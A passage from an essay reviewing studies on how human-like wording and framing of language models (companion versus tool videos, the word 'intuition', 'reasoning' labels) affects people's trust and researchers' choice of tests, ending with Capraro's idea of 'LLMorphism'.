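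The evidence that wording has no effect is weakest on the questions closest to what models can do. Two of these were about whether AI will be as good as human doctors or teachers in 10 to 20 years. Among people who read about language models, the result for doctors was inconclusive, and the result for teachers was weak evidence that wording did matter. The evidence for no effect was stronger on whether people would prefer an AI doctor or teacher, and on whether safety testing works.

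### Videos about machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) did find a clear effect in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, but they changed more than the words. They made three videos, each under five minutes, based on Dennett's three ways of explaining a system. One explained how language models work and presented them as machines, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

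People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings, averaging 2.76 against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference appeared for thinking and emotions but not for bodily states such as feeling tired. It remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own. But trust in the models was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77.

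Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Some of Theta's replies contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities had completely banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with such replies. This caution could help people avoid wrong answers, but it could also lead them to reject correct ones, because half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer.

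A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that few of the studies it covers directly manipulate human-like framing, so it is hard to estimate how much the framing contributes. Many studies use short tasks or measure people only once, so nobody can say whether a small effect fades after an hour or builds up over years of reading headlines, or who is most susceptible. The review also describes an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which a system that called itself "I" instead of "the system" didn't seem more human-like overall, so findings about one human-like expression may not hold for another.

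None of these experiments isolates the word "intuition", so its effect on listeners is unknown. A simple experiment could measure it. Two groups would read that GPT-4 solved 88 percent of a set of trick problems when told to answer briefly, and one group would also read that it has "well-developed intuition". Both would then predict its scores on new tasks, such as the car wash question, a long sum and the children's counting game. If the word misleads people about which tasks a model does well, the group that read it should make less accurate predictions. Most existing studies would miss this effect because they ask how much people trust a system or what they think of AI.

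### Too much credit and too little

The products in the study by Inie and colleagues were hypothetical, so people's preference for one description over another can't show whether they trusted a product too much or too little. To find that out, researchers would need a system whose answers they know to be right or wrong.

The review describes such a study, by Shaw and Nave. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Good advice improved people's scores, while bad advice pushed them below the scores of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. The study shows that people accept false answers from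 AI, but not that human-like words make them do so, because the researchers didn't vary how they described the assistant.

In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, also in the review, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. If the same holds for the word "intuition", people who take it to mean skill may rely on the model more, and those who take it to mean a gut feeling may rely on it less. But the study found only a correlation, and people may credit ChatGPT with knowledge because its advice has been good.

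Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, offer an explanation that fits these results, though they report no experiment of their own. They argue that human-like terms make a system seem able to take over a judgement, but whether people let it depends on whether they think it knows better than they do. We believe other people can think, for example, but wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. This would explain why the companion video raised people's opinion of a model's mind without raising their trust. Lack and colleagues also warn that people who see a system do one narrow task well may assume it is good at many others. The phrase "good intuition" encourages this mistake more than "solves most trap questions" does, because it describes a general ability.

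People also reject good advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own ability ignored AI recommendations they should have accepted. They did so because they misjudged themselves, which describing the machine differently would not correct. Plain words can still lower expectations. In the first experiment by Langer and colleagues, people thought a "decision support system" and a "sophisticated statistical model" were less capable than "artificial intelligence", though all three terms could refer to the same software. The claim that machines lack mathematical intuition led many people to underrate them, but nobody has measured how much the word "intuition" contributed.

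### How a name can decide the test

Words can also affect researchers' judgements by influencing which tests they run. A researcher who thinks of a model as a System 1 thinker may test it with questions that psychologists have collected over decades to catch people who answer too quickly. If the model gives the tempting answer, the label seems right, and if it doesn't, the researcher may decide that the model has outgrown System 1. Either way, the test covers only the mistakes that people make.

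This is roughly what happened with the trap questions. GPT-3 fell for them more often than people did, as the label predicted, and GPT-4 hardly ever did, so a researcher who stopped there would have thought the problem solved. But much newer models lose count in a children's counting game, which such a test would never include because the game doesn't tempt people into a wrong answer.

Ibrahim and Cheng recommend an approach by McCoy and colleagues, who start from the fact that the model is trained to predict the next token and ask where such a system is likely to go wrong. They predict, for example, that it will do worse on tasks and answers that are rare in text, even when people would find them no harder than common ones. They found such failures even in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On this approach, a good test of quick answers would vary how common the questions are in text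 while keeping their difficulty for people constant, which a System 1 test has no reason to do.

The label "reasoning" raises the same concern. According to the review, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's written steps its "thoughts" has led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. They would call the steps "intermediate computations".

Comparing models with humans can also lead to a good test. Ackerman asked whether models know what they know, and adapted a method that psychologists had used on animals. McCoy and colleagues also took their approach from cognitive science, although they look for differences between models and people. These tests were informative because the model could fail in ways the comparison didn't predict. The evidence that labels have misdirected research consists of examples like these, since nobody can rerun a field's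 history under different names.

### Seeing people as language models

The comparison can also change how people think about themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thought works like a language model. Capraro describes it as the reverse of the old habit of taking fluent speech as a sign of a mind. Now that machines speak fluently without obviously having a mind, people may conclude that their own speech doesn't take much of one either.

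Capraro suggests that the belief could spread by analogy, as people notice that models and humans produce similar sentences and assume that similar processes lie behind them. It could also spread through vocabulary. People have described the mind in terms of hydraulics, clockwork and computers, and they can now say that a friend is "hallucinating" or that an opinion is only "training data". Lack and colleagues note that brain scientists also borrow concepts from computing, and think this makes the brain look simpler than it is.

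Capraro accepts that people, like language models, predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. LLMorphism is the mistake of treating similar output as enough evidence of a similar mind. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that human thought is largely pattern-matching, but they don't make this mistake, because they also cite evidence from people. Simon equated intuition with recognition thirty years before ChatGPT, so a modest view of human intuition doesn't depend on language models.

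Capraro presents the consequences as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Employers who see staff as producers of text may find it easier to replace them. Teachers may accept a fluent answer as proof that a student has understood. People may ask less often why someone did something and whether that person should be held responsible. Nurses, therapists and teachers of small children may be less prone to the belief because they constantly deal with things that people don't put into words.

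The example from medicine is the most relevant to intuition. Doctors and nurses learn a great deal from how patients look, move and sound. If they came to think of patients mainly as sources of text, they might overlook someone who talks normally but is visibly getting worse. An experienced nurse can notice such a patient just by walking past the bed.
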